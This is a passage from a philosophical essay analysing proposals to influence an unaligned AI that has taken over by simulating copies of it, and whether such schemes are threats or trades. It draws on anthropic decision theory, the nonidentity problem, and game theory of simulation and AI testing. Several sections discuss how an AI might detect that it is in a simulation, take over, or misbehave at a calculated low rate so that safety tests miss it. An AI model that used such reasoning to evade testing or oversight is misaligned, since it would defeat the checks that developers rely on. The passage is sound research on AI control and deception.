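The questioner's last resort is to carry out the threat anyway, for no good reason. Soares first replies that the AI might as well ignore him, because the punishment then doesn't exactly depend on whether it gives in. That seems wrong if the questioner punishes every AI that refuses and no others, because the punishment then does depend on what the AI does, however foolish it is to inflict it. But a reputation for refusing would not keep him away, just as it would not keep away the robber who has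 bet that his victim won't pay, so by Soares's own first condition he isn't making a threat.

Soares is more cautious a few lines later, where he says only that it isn't clear the AI would give in even then. He thinks that depends on who else might pretend to be equally reckless if pretending worked.

Matolcsi proposes a much milder plan, asking for one planet instead of half the universe and including no deliberate misery. Matolcsi also thinks Soares may be right that a smart AI wouldn't give in to threats. But where the AI cares about its own experiences, Soares judges both plans the same way, by comparing its situation with one in which nobody made copies. By that standard, treating the copies kindly helps only if they do about as well as the AI would have done on its own.

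### Relying on a mistake

The scheme could still work on an AI that cares about its instances and gives in to threats. Soares replies that if the scheme needs "a particular sort of silly AI", then any success would be due to whatever makes the AI silly in that way and keeps it so. He thinks people are about as likely to produce an AI that is irrational in exactly the required way as an aligned one, and with an aligned AI they wouldn't need the scheme.

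Soares makes a similar argument about values in his 2022 essay. Training an AI with simple sensory signals doesn't mean it will end up wanting those signals. He expects it would probably pursue various things that happened to accompany them during training. People who hope to frighten an AI with low rewards are therefore assuming they can choose what it cares about, which is a large part of the problem they failed to solve.

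Calling the AI silly assumes an answer to a disputed question. Elga's Dr. Evil cares about his own experiences and surrenders, and a causal decision theorist would say he is right to, because the letter has already arrived and he may be the one facing torture. But Soares's practical point doesn't depend on the answer. The scheme works only if the AI has instance-weighted preferences and no policy of refusing threats, and its designers don't know how to ensure either.

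Even if they got such an AI by luck, others could exploit the same weakness. Greenblatt expects that many simulators would compete to extract its resources, until extracting more would use up as much as it gained. Humanity could then gain little, though it might still trade with whoever ended up with the resources. Another commenter doubts that an AI like this would take over the world, because others would learn to exploit it first. Matolcsi accepted that this competition would probably make his special terms fail.

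The AI could also run simulations of its own. Soares remarks in passing that the AI has much more control than humanity over the number of copies. In his example, the survivors' trillion copies have the same total measure as 1,000 copies in the AI's branches, because those branches make up almost all of reality. If the AI took over, ran a million copies of its younger self and treated them well, they would outweigh the survivors' copies by 1,000 to 1, so it could take over with little fear of being in a simulation run by humans.

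Matolcsi mentions this strategy in his post and says he doesn't know how to reason about it. He later argues that running the simulations would take few resources, and that most would go to outbidding what humanity offers the copies. That is a good answer if the AI wants planets, but an AI that only wants to survive could presumably satisfy each copy with a server.

Simulators might also try to cause the mistake themselves. Matolcsi had suggested tampering with a simulated AI's estimate of how often civilizations solve alignment. Soares thinks even a superintelligence would find it hard to fool another about whether it is in a simulation without intercepting a great many of its "internal sanity checks". He adds that doing this would strain any trade between them and that it "flirts with being a technical-threat".

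He doesn't explain the remark, but the two conditions suggest a reason. An AI that values its ability to reason is worse off because of the interference, whether it accepts or refuses the offer. The simulators would also have no reason to interfere if they knew it would make the same decision regardless. If the AI doesn't mind the interference in itself, the simulators are cheating it rather than threatening it, since it would have lost nothing by refusing.

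Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a cruder deception in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some AI researchers have suggested training an AI in a small simulation, releasing it into a larger one, and repeating this until it can no longer be sure that any world is real. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to recognize the real world easily. Reality would be the first place it had seen that could explain how it came to exist, and the first with far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. The AI could also make a brilliant stock trade and watch the response. There might be a billion trades over the next day, each with human intelligence behind it, and they would be extremely hard to fake.

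This is a strong argument against anything that today's developers could build, but a weaker one against Matolcsi's simulators, who would have the resources of many galaxies and could use real planets if necessary. *If Anyone Builds It* separately argues that an AI would have no particular reason to think such powerful simulators cared what it did to humans, and that if it took remote possibilities like this seriously, it would also have to consider an alien who would be upset if it *didn't* kill humans. Matolcsi published his plan partly to give AIs a reason to favor the possibility of simulators who care about humans, and no known published plan similarly supports the possibility of such an alien.

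### Matolcsi's and Greenblatt's replies

Matolcsi largely accepts that the argument holds for ideal reasoners, but he finds his critics "weirdly overconfident" that the first AI to take over will reason like one. He thinks there is a decent chance that it will follow something like causal decision theory, which he believes is very common among humans. Such an AI might eventually lose everything to other simulators, but if humanity's descendants were the first simulators it thought of, it might already have made its concessions to them. One commenter disagrees about humans, saying that people's natural responses to threats show that they don't follow causal decision theory.

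He also argues that the copies would take very few resources compared with what humanity would give the AI. If humanity is going to give away ten million planets anyway, it can give ten to each of a million copies instead of all ten million to one. If humans and the AI control branches of equal measure, the AI has an even chance of receiving ten million planets when there is one copy, and is almost certain to receive ten when there are a million.

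By the formula above, an AI that values every planet equally finds the two offers equally good relative to what it gives up. But an AI that cares much less about its ten-millionth planet than its first should prefer the second offer, and one that treats 99.9999% as certainty might too. This seems to be the best argument for running many copies, because it doesn't require the AI to give in to a threat, only to value planets or handle probabilities differently from Soares's spiral-maker.

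Matolcsi answered the charge of making threats by saying in the comments that he was trying to deal with AIs that want paperclips, which lose nothing they care about when someone simulates them. That is a sufficient answer for those AIs, but his post also sets terms for AIs that want only to survive, and under those terms a simulated AI that refuses may face a 75% chance of being switched off. He says that even there he is asking for very little and offering something very good, the chance to live on in another universe. An AI that cares about its average chance of survival does give up very little, one tenth of a percentage point in the table. But a small demand can still be a threat, since the victim of the robber in the alley would rather not have met him even if he took very little money.

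Greenblatt concedes more, agreeing that if the AI cares about its own experiences in this way, simulating it "could be a threat", which he calls unfortunate. He says he hasn't really analyzed the case and would prefer to set it aside. Still, he thinks people could probably reach a deal with AIs that are happy to be simulated as long as they get, say, a millionth of the universe.

The simulators could avoid making a threat by paying every copy enough to be as well off as the AI would have been without the scheme, and giving a bonus to copies that complied. The AI would then lose nothing by refusing and gain something by accepting. Suppose that a copy needs a millionth of the universe to be that well off. If the simulators paid this only to copies that complied, a copy that refused would still be worse off, and the AI could complain as before.

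Each copy would then take a millionth of a universe, so the survivors could run at most a million, even without bonuses, far fewer than the trillion in Soares's example. If humanity survived in only one branch in a billion, a million copies would leave the AI about 99.9% confident that it was in base reality. If humanity survived in half of all branches, it could use a thousandth of its universe to run 1,000 copies, and the AI would be about 99.9% confident that it was one of them.

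## How the verdict depends on what the agent values

Soares had one objection to the simulations for AIs that want the world to be a certain way and another for AIs that care about their own experiences. But among AIs of the second kind, one might care about the average welfare of its instances, another about their total welfare, and a third only about continuing to exist. They could reach different verdicts on whether simulators offering the same terms were threatening them.

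### One proposal, several agents

Suppose an AI has taken over its world and would get 1 unit of whatever it values if nobody interfered. Simulators then run 1,000 copies of it. They give 0.01 units to each copy that does what they ask and 0.001 to each copy that refuses. In base reality, the AI keeps 0.9 units if it complies and the full unit if it refuses. The original and its copies reason alike, so they all make the same choice. The simulators gain if the AI complies, and they would not copy an AI that was sure to refuse. The first condition for a threat therefore holds, and only the comparison with the baseline is in doubt.

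An AI that adds up its instances' shares gets 1,000 × 0.01 + 0.9 = 10.9 if it complies and 1,000 × 0.001 + 1 = 2 if it refuses. An AI that cares about the average divides both totals by 1,001. If nobody makes a proposal, there is only one instance, so the total and the average are both 1. The table extends this to other agents and other terms, using invented numbers.

| What the agent values | No proposal | Complies | Refuses | Verdict |
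|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average over its instances | 1 | 0.011 | 0.002 | Threat |
| The total over its instances | 1 | 10.9 | 2 | Trade |
| The total, if refusing copies get −1 | 1 | 10.9 | −999 | Throffer |
| The total, if refusing copies get −1 and complying copies get 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −999 | Threat |
| Only the instance in base reality | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Offer not worth taking |
| Paperclips, if the copies' shares are pleasant experiences | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | Offer not worth taking |
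| Paperclips, if the copies' shares are real paperclips | 1 | 10.9 | 2 | Trade |
| Real paperclips, but no more than 1 unit of them | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing at stake |

The averaging AI would prefer that the simulators had left it alone, whether it complies or refuses, while the totaling AI is glad of the proposal in both cases. Yet once the copies exist, both AIs comply, because dividing the totals for complying and refusing by 1,001 doesn't change which is larger. The simulators therefore could not tell from the AI's compliance whether they had traded with it or threatened it.

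If the simulators make refusing copies miserable, at −1 each, the totaling AI also stands to lose by refusing. It still does better by complying than if nobody had approached it, so the proposal is a throffer. The proposal becomes a threat in the strict sense if each complying copy gets less than 0.0001, because the copies' shares then add up to less than the tenth of a unit that the AI gives up in base reality.

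The letter to Ines is a throffer whether she values the average or the total number of good years. Without it, she would have felled the wood and had 5 good years. With it, her ten instances average 18 good years if they spare the wood and −0.4 if they fell it, for totals of 180 and −4. If the company promised each copy three good years instead of twenty, the letter would become a threat to an Ines who cared about the average, because sparing the wood would average only 2.7 good years, fewer than the 5 she would have had without the letter. An Ines who cared about the total would still be better off, with 27 good years instead of 5.

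Simulators could threaten an AI that wants only paperclips by destroying paperclips or preventing someone from making them, but not by making its copies miserable.

An AI might also give simulated instances some weight, but less than it gives the one in base reality. If each copy counts for a fraction *s* of an ordinary instance, the total is 10*s* + 0.9 if the AI complies and *s* + 1 if it refuses. Complying is better when *s* is more than about 1.1%. When *s* is below 1%, complying also leaves the AI worse off than if there had been no proposal. The offer is then like the beans for the cow, which the owner can turn down without losing anything.

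The last row of the table describes an AI with a satiable goal. If it has taken over, it would have had all the paperclips it wanted without the simulators, so only a penalty could change its behavior, not a reward. It might value a payment in worlds where it had failed to take over.

### AIs that want to survive or finish a task

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi hopes to get better terms from AIs that want only to survive, because they have little use for more planets. But this also means that simulators can offer such an AI little and can take a great deal away from it.

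Under his terms, a simulated AI is certain to survive if it hands over power, has a 50% chance if it only spares people, and has at most a 25% chance if it harms them. With 1,000 copies instead of the nine assumed earlier, an AI that was certain to survive on its own would have an average chance of about 99.999%, 50% and 25% in those three cases, respectively. A paperclip-maker would have gained ten planets by leaving everyone unharmed, but this AI would lose half its chance of survival.

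The verdict changes if the AI was already at risk in base reality, where rival AIs or aliens might destroy it. Suppose its chance of surviving there is *b*. If it refuses, its average chance is (250 + *b*)/1,001. When *b* is 25% or less, this is at least as good as *b*, so the terms are a trade. An AI with a 60% chance on its own would raise it to near certainty by handing over power and lower it to about 25% by refusing, so for this AI the terms are a throffer. They are a threat in the strict sense only if *b* is above about 99.999%.

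When an AI values survival, Soares's complaint that it would be better off if nobody had made the offer therefore applies only if it was already almost certain to survive. An AI whose survival was slightly less certain would instead complain that refusing now exposes it to a danger the simulators created. The simulators could remove this danger by never switching off a copy, but then they would have no influence over an AI that wanted only to survive. If that AI was already sure to survive, they could offer it no trade.

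For an AI with a large but limited task, the effect of these terms depends on whether it cares who completes the task. If it doesn't, the instance in base reality can complete it, and switching off copies elsewhere does not affect its goal. If it wants to complete the task itself, each instance has something to lose, and the calculation is the same as for an agent that values survival.

### Summing and averaging in anthropic decision theory

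Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works out how people who differ in how they care about their copies should decide, without first asking how likely each is to be a copy. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

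Suppose the coupon costs £*x*. If the coin landed heads, she buys one coupon and loses *x*. If it landed tails, she buys two and gains 2(1 − *x*). A woman who adds up the gains of all her wakings expects

½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

and should pay anything up to about 67p. If she cares about the average over her wakings, she counts the two gains after tails as one, and expects

½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

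so she should stop at 50p. Someone devoted to a cause, who would spend every penny on it, should pay the same as the first woman, because the cause receives both gains.

People usually explain prices like these by what Beauty believes about the coin. She would pay 67p if she woke two-thirds confident of tails, and 50p if she woke 50% confident. Armstrong keeps the chance of tails at 50% and derives both prices from what Beauty cares about.

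The totaling and averaging AIs made the same choice above because the copies were certain to exist. Like the two women, they choose differently when the number of instances is in doubt. Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability *p* that the simulators exist and have run their 1,000 copies, and that otherwise it is alone. For the totaling AI, complying is worth 10.9*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it complies if *p* is above about 1.1%. For the averaging AI, complying is worth 0.0109*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 0.002*p* + (1 − *p*), so it complies only if *p* is above about 92%. Simulators who wanted to influence the averaging AI would therefore have to convince it that they very probably exist and have run the copies.

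An averaging agent might also include other people in the average. Armstrong shows that the coupon price then rises from 50p toward 67p as the population grows, because one extra waking makes less difference to the number of people in the average. With ten other people, the price is about 65p. An AI that averaged over billions of people as well as its own instances would comply at about the same *p* as the totaling AI, but it might still wish the simulators had left it alone. If everyone else is as well off as the AI would have been if left alone, adding 1,000 instances with a hundredth of a unit each lowers the average. The proposal is then still a threat to this AI, even though the AI chooses as if it were trading.

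Armstrong's argument relies on people's ability to commit themselves. Before she goes to sleep, Beauty can work out the best price and commit to paying it. If a laboratory creates one or two women from scratch after the toss, nobody exists beforehand to make that commitment. Armstrong argues that they should still choose as if someone had, because the history of a problem shouldn't affect its solution. He imagines offering Beauty, while she is deciding, the chance to restore her memories from before the experiment for a fee. It seems she shouldn't pay, since she would learn nothing useful from them. This matters for simulated AIs because simulators might also build an AI from scratch and give it a past that never happened.

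The simulators' copies would probably differ slightly from the AI in base reality, so it is less obvious that they would all choose alike. Armstrong lets agents assume that their decisions are linked if the assumption would come true whenever they both made it. In his example, each of two devotees of a cause has a 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because of its color. They can assume that they will make the same choice if the price is below 67p or above 72p, but not if it is in between. By the same reasoning, slight differences between an AI and its copies should matter only when complying is about as good as refusing.

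Selfish agents are harder to analyse. Two selfish copies can each want everything for themselves, so their preferences sound identical but conflict. Two patriots who each support their own country whatever it does can likewise be on opposite sides of a war. Because the copies' preferences conflict, an earlier self cannot simply commit both of them to a price. Armstrong gets an answer by adding the principle that agents with the same choices, possible joint decisions and payoffs should make the same decision. He concedes that a causal decision theorist might reject this principle.

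Even with this principle, the answer depends on what selfishness means. Armstrong gives two versions. The difference is clearest when a laboratory creates both Beauty and her duplicate, Snow White, after tails, but only one of them after heads. A "physically" selfish Beauty cares only about her own body. If the coin landed heads and the laboratory created Snow White, Beauty counts the outcome as 0, because nothing that happens is good or bad for her. The chance that the coin landed heads and Beauty exists is ¼, so her expected gain is ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*), and she pays up to 67p. A "psychologically" selfish Beauty counts whoever exists after heads as herself, because that person has the same mind, so she pays up to 50p.

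Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, is less sure that treating these differences as preferences solves anything, and asks in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) where such preferences are supposed to come from. This is a fair question about an AI, whose training might well teach it to value its own survival. But it is hard to see what would determine whether it cares about the total or the average over copies it has never met.

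### Comparing a copy with nothing

The averaging AI's complaint is odd because no particular instance seems entitled to make it. If every instance refuses, the one in base reality has 1 unit, the same as it would have had without the proposal. Each copy has 0.001 units, and without the proposal it would not have existed. The average has fallen from 1 to 0.002, even though no instance has lost anything.

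This is a version of the nonidentity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces it to the idea that, in Derek Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone". That idea is hard to apply to choices that determine who will exist. In a case from Gregory Kavka, a rich man pays a couple $50,000 under a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. The child suffers, but its life is worth living. If the couple had refused and had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have conceived at a different moment and had a different child. The contract therefore made nobody worse off, though most people think signing it was outrageous.

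A copy in a simulation is in much the same position as the slave child, since it exists only because someone wanted to use it in a bargain. Under Matolcsi's rule, every being the simulators create should end up glad to have existed. But the slave child might well be glad to be alive, so following the rule doesn't show that the simulators have treated the copies properly. Some philosophers think the wrong in such cases lies in the creators' motives or attitudes. If so, simulators might wrong a copy without making it worse off.

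Whether the simulators are threatening the copy is a separate question that depends on whether we can compare a life with no life at all. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel (2019) describes two main answers. Symmetric comparativists hold that a good life is better for a person than not existing, and that a bad life is worse. Noncomparativists hold that existing cannot be better or worse for anyone than not existing.

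The philosopher John Broome defends the second answer with an argument that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz examine in *The Value of Existence* (2015). If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, it would have been worse for her never to have lived. But if she had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for. So it cannot be better for her to live.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that nothing would have been worse for her if she had never existed, but deny that this follows from saying that her life is better for her than nonexistence. Being better for someone is a relation between a person and two states. The person must exist for the relation to hold, but a state can be compared without ever coming about. So while she is alive, we can truly say that her life is better for her than nonexistence. If she had never lived, the relation would not have held, and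 there would have been no loss. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, also reject the usual metaphysical argument against such comparisons. They think that if it worked, it would prove that no world is better than any other for anyone.

The technical definition of a threat relies on the same problematic kind of comparison, because it refers to how the target would have fared without the proposal, and for a copy there is no such fact. But if Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, we can still ask whether the life the simulators give a copy is worse for it than no life. A copy that gets −1 units for refusing can complain on this ground, but one that gets 0.001 cannot. Matolcsi's rule then does have some justification, since simulators who follow it never give a copy a life that is worse for it than no life.

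Someone who rejects all such comparisons has to say that even a copy in torment is no worse off for having been created. The philosopher David Heyd accepts the equivalent result for children, arguing that bringing a child into existence cannot wrong it, however terrible its life will be. Applied to simulations, his view implies that simulators never make a copy worse off by creating it, and that only the original's position has a baseline. The original loses nothing by refusing, so the proposal would not be a threat to any instance, whatever the simulators did to the copies.

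This is hard to believe, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give a simpler case against it. Suppose we can bring about either a future in which everyone has an excellent life or one in which a different set of people have hellish lives, and people alive now fare equally well in both. If existing can never be better or worse for someone than not existing, and one future can be better than another only by being better for someone, then we cannot say that the first future is better.

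The difficulty disappears if the copies would have existed anyway. Suppose historians were running the same 1,000 simulations to study the past, and giving each AI 0.005 units when they finished. Then someone persuades them to give 0.01 to AIs that comply and 0.001 to those that refuse instead. Each copy now has an ordinary baseline of 0.005, which is less than it gets for complying and more than it gets for refusing. The totals are 6 with no proposal, 10.9 for complying and 2 for refusing, and the averages are these numbers divided by 1,001. Because the proposal doesn't change the number of instances, the totaling and averaging AIs now agree that it is a throffer.

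When a proposal does create new instances, an AI that adds up or averages over them faces the same problems as moral theories that rank populations. An AI that adds faces a version of Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that an enormous number of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Simulators could run a million copies with a hundred-thousandth of a unit each, 10 units in total, and ask the AI in base reality to give up almost everything it had. The AI would count this as a very good trade, even though every instance would have only a tiny share.

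Averaging has a different drawback. In a case Parfit called "Hell Three", everyone's life is far worse than no life, and adding people whose lives are slightly less terrible raises the average. An averaging AI that was alone and suffering at −10 would welcome 1,000 copies suffering at −5, because they would raise the average to about −5. Creating them doesn't seem to do anyone a favor, including the AI.

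Critical-level theories avoid the most extreme results of simple adding by subtracting a fixed amount for each life, so that a life just above zero lowers the total. In the original example, if the AI subtracts 0.001 units or less for each instance, the proposal is still a trade. If it subtracts between 0.001 and 0.0099, complying is better than the baseline and refusing is worse, so the proposal is a throffer. If it subtracts more than 0.0099, the proposal is a threat. A small difference in how good an instance's life must be to raise the total can therefore change the verdict.

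### A selfish agent before and after the message

Suppose the AI in the example is selfish in the ordinary sense and cares only about what happens to itself. Before any message arrives, it has no reason to doubt that it is in base reality, and it considers how it would respond to the simulators' proposal. Refusing would leave it with 1 unit and complying with 0.9. The simulators can harm only its copies, so it regards the proposal as an offer not worth taking and plans to refuse.

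When the message arrives, the AI still cares only about itself, but it accepts Elga's argument that it should consider itself equally likely to be any of the 1,001 instances. It now expects 0.0109 units if it complies and 0.002 if it refuses, so it wants to comply.

The AI can then disagree with its earlier self about whether the simulators are threatening it. Its answer depends on how it treats the possibility that it would never have existed. If it counts nonexistence as 0, as Armstrong's physically selfish Beauty does, its baseline is a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the original with 1 unit, which is worth about 0.001. Complying and refusing are both better than that, so the proposal is a trade. If the AI instead assumes it would have been the original, as a psychologically selfish agent would, the baseline is 1 and the proposal is a threat. The first calculation gives the same verdict as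 adding up the instances, and the second gives the same verdict as averaging them. Similarly, the physically selfish Beauty pays the totaling price and the psychologically selfish Beauty pays the averaging price.

In a note, Armstrong raises an objection to the first calculation. We can imagine not knowing which person we will turn out to be, but it isn't clear that we can imagine not knowing whether we exist. An AI reading the message knows that it exists, so it may find it strange to give most of the weight in its baseline to a situation where it doesn't.

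Dai discussed the instability of selfish preferences in an earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?*. A comment under it gives a simple case. You are about to be copied, and one of the two resulting people will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, you have an even chance of becoming either person, so you would like the chooser to be generous, because you expect 1 unit if she is and half a unit if she is selfish. But after the copying, a selfish chooser takes the 1 unit for herself.

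A commenter on Dai's 2023 post concludes that it is always irrational not to commit yourself in advance to caring about your copies, much like repeatedly giving in to temptations that you know you will regret. This seems right if you might become any of the copies. But an AI that is sure it will remain the original has the opposite incentive. It would like to commit all 1,001 instances to caring only about the one in base reality, because they would then refuse and it would keep its whole unit. The copies would be worse off, but before the message arrives the AI doesn't expect to be one of them.

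Whether copies follow such a commitment depends on how their selfishness works, and Dai's earlier post describes three designs. An agent of the first type cares about its own perceptions. Each copy has its own perceptions, so it fears what the simulators may do to it and complies with them. An agent of the second type has a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of one particular agent. If the description picks out the AI in base reality, every copy works for that AI's benefit and refuses the simulators, even though refusing leaves the copy with less.

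The third type of agent starts by caring about everyone and, with each new observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. The original AI and its copies have all had the same experiences and read the same message, so the AI would still care about all of them when it decided. It would stop caring about some of them only after their observations differed, for example if the simulators revealed themselves to some instances and not to others.

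Dai thinks the second type doesn't fit humans, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. One reader replies that a person's goals could point to whoever has them, just as the same file location refers to different data on different computers. That may explain how people can be selfish without a description, but if someone is copied, the copy's pointer refers to the copy, whereas a copied description would still refer to the original.

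The first and third types would both want to change themselves if they could foresee such situations. An AI of the third type would freeze its current values so that later observations could not narrow them further. Dai suggests that a person might instead regard the narrowing as a mistake and try to return to her earlier values. If she went back to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. An AI that did the same would care about its copies as much as about itself, but it would still have to decide whether to care about their total or their average.

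## Predicting an agent without creating copies

The company's nine copies of Ines serve two purposes. The company watches them decide to learn what the real Ines will do, and the copies' prospects of happiness or misery give her a reason to spare the wood. If the company could learn her decision another way, it might not need copies that can suffer. Game theorists have studied prediction separately, in models where simulating an agent reveals its plans and has no other effect on it.

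### Paying to learn what an agent will do

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of utility to simulate the other. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and then chooses its best response.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage it. If she trusts Bobble and the AI cooperates, each side makes $25,000. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to steal, in which case Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she declines the offer, neither gains anything. Bobble would make more by stealing than by cooperating if she trusted it, so she declines.

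Now suppose that Bobble shares some of the AI's code, and that for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. If Bobble has told the AI to steal with probability *d*, her expected gains in thousands of dollars are:

Trusting blindly: 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d*

Simulating first: 25(1 − *d*) − 7 = 18 − 25*d*

These are equal when *d* is 7%. Bobble makes $25,000 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. By stealing, it makes $150,000 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates, so it does equally well by stealing or cooperating when she trusts it blindly one time in six. So in one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), Bobble steals 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times in six. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The equilibrium in which she walks away remains.

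Alice runs the simulation five times in six at any cost up to $20,000, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between stealing and not stealing. As the cost falls, Bobble steals less often, and does so only 1% of the time if the programmer charges $1,000.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players when a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, provided that simulating takes few enough resources. Their result covers games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the player who might be simulated could first commit to an action. In these games, except those with certain kinds of ties, the option to simulate creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it.

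Nobody in this example makes a threat. In the model, the simulator always makes her best response, which rules out threats she would rather not carry out. If Alice finds that Bobble would steal, she keeps her money, as she would have if Bobble had never approached her. Bobble gains if it cooperates and loses nothing if she catches it, so the arrangement is a trade.

Information can still do harm even if no copy suffers. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that would earn them 100 each. The second partner then protects the savings with a four-letter password, and the first can try to guess it. A correct guess gives the first partner 200 and leaves the second with −10, while a wrong guess sends the first to jail. Without simulation, the first partner doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If simulation is cheap, the first partner would learn the password and steal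 the money. The second foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. Any other method of predicting the password would cause the same loss.

Simulation can even hurt the simulator alone. In one game, the second player does better by choosing left than right, whatever the first player does. The first player knows this and chooses down, so the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If the first player can simulate the second for free, the second becomes predictable and can therefore commit to right, knowing that the first will see this and choose up. The first player then gets 1 and the second gets 2.

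All this assumes that the simulation reveals even the outcome of any random choice the AI makes. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) suppose instead that the simulator learns only the probabilities. In their version of the trust game, Alice and Bob make $20,000 each if Bob's robot cooperates, but the robot can instead steal $100,000 from Alice. Having paid for a simulation, Alice will trust any robot that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or about 83%, so Bob has no reason to choose one that cooperates more often. But at 83% Alice only breaks even before counting the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't simulate the robot, and she walks away as before.

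Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially, risking $25,000 so that she and Bob can each make $10,000. To keep her full trust, Bob must now choose a robot that cooperates at least 88% of the time, which leaves her about $5,900 to cover the cost of the simulation. Randomness also helps the business partners, because a simulation that reveals only probabilities can't reveal a randomly chosen password.

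Kovařík and colleagues say that their results also apply to other forms of prediction. Alice doesn't need to run a copy of the robot if she can work out what it will do by reading its code.

### When the copies also apply pressure

A simulation can also change an agent's behavior if the agent can't tell whether it is in one. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) separates this effect from the information a simulation provides. In the paper's model, a developer who wants to deploy a possibly misaligned AI first runs it on several simulated tasks, wiping its memory after each so that it can't tell a test from the real task. The paper calls the information gained the screening effect, because a misaligned AI will sometimes misbehave in a test and reveal that it is misaligned. It calls the change in behavior the disciplining effect, because a misaligned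 AI that wants to be deployed will sometimes behave well when it would rather not, even in the real task.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a developer runs 1,000 tests and, if the AI passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. The AI gains 1 each time it misbehaves in real use and nothing otherwise. If it misbehaves with probability *p* in each test and each real use, its expected gain is (1 − *p*)^1000 × 10,000*p*, which is largest when *p* is 1/1,001. The tests then have a 63% chance of exposing it. If they don't, it misbehaves only about ten times in 10,000 uses.

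Testing disciplines the AI without punishment, because an AI that fails a test is not deployed. Suppose a misaligned AI in the model of Chen and colleagues gains 4 by misbehaving on the real task and loses 1 by behaving well. With enough tests and a binding deployment policy, the developer can get it to behave well up to 80% of the time. At 80%, its expected gain is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, the same as if the developer had never deployed it.

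If the developer would otherwise have deployed a misaligned AI untested, the tests leave it worse off. But they don't meet Soares's first condition for a threat. If the AI "refuses" by misbehaving in a test, the developer learns what she wanted to know, so she is better off than if she had deployed it without testing.

Two agents can also put this pressure on each other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before acting, they watch a simulation of themselves playing the same game. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that no further simulation runs. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

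Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each agent, mutual defection is worth 1, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5. Each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection in one of the simulations below it. An agent that has to act has a 1% chance of being real. If it is real, it gains 2 by defecting. If it is simulated, the agents above will see it defect and then defect too, so the real agent loses 2. The expected gain from defecting is therefore 0.02 and the expected loss is 1.98, so the agent cooperates.

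Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to one that the agents repeat indefinitely. A single simulation with no simulation nested inside it wouldn't be enough, because agents who had just watched it would know they were real.

They contrast their device with Elga's example, pointing out that a threat to torture a simulated agent has no effect if that agent cares only about the real world. Their simulated agents do care only about the real world, and they cooperate because of what their choices will lead the real agents to do.

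This kind of pressure can still produce unfair results. For example, the agents might settle on a rule that lets one exploit the other whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, and the victim would have to accept this or face constant defection. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use the device only when everyone gains, because each person would have to agree to let an AI that the device can simulate act for them. Ines's case differs because she never gave the company that kind of consent.

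### Proofs instead of simulations

Two agents that each simulate the other separately face an endless regress, because each simulation must include the other agent simulating the first. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes Oesterheld's solution, a program that cooperates outright with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. Eventually one of the nested programs cooperates without simulating, which ends the regress.

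*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) examines which outcomes programs of this general kind can sustain. If the programs still halt when someone replaces one of them with another that halts, each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. This limits how far one program can exploit another, but that minimum may be well below what the players would have had without programs.

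Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between such agents, argues that they can write proofs about each other instead of simulating each other. Writing proofs takes much less computation and avoids the regress. He recommends using Payor's Lemma, whose proof takes only six steps.

Let *x* be the statement that both agents cooperate, and let *S* be the statement "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". Suppose each agent's rule is to cooperate if it can prove *S*, and each knows the other's rule.

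1. If *x* is true, then *S* is true.
2. So if there is a proof of *x*, there is also a proof of *S*.
3. If there is a proof of *S*, both agents cooperate, which makes *x* true.
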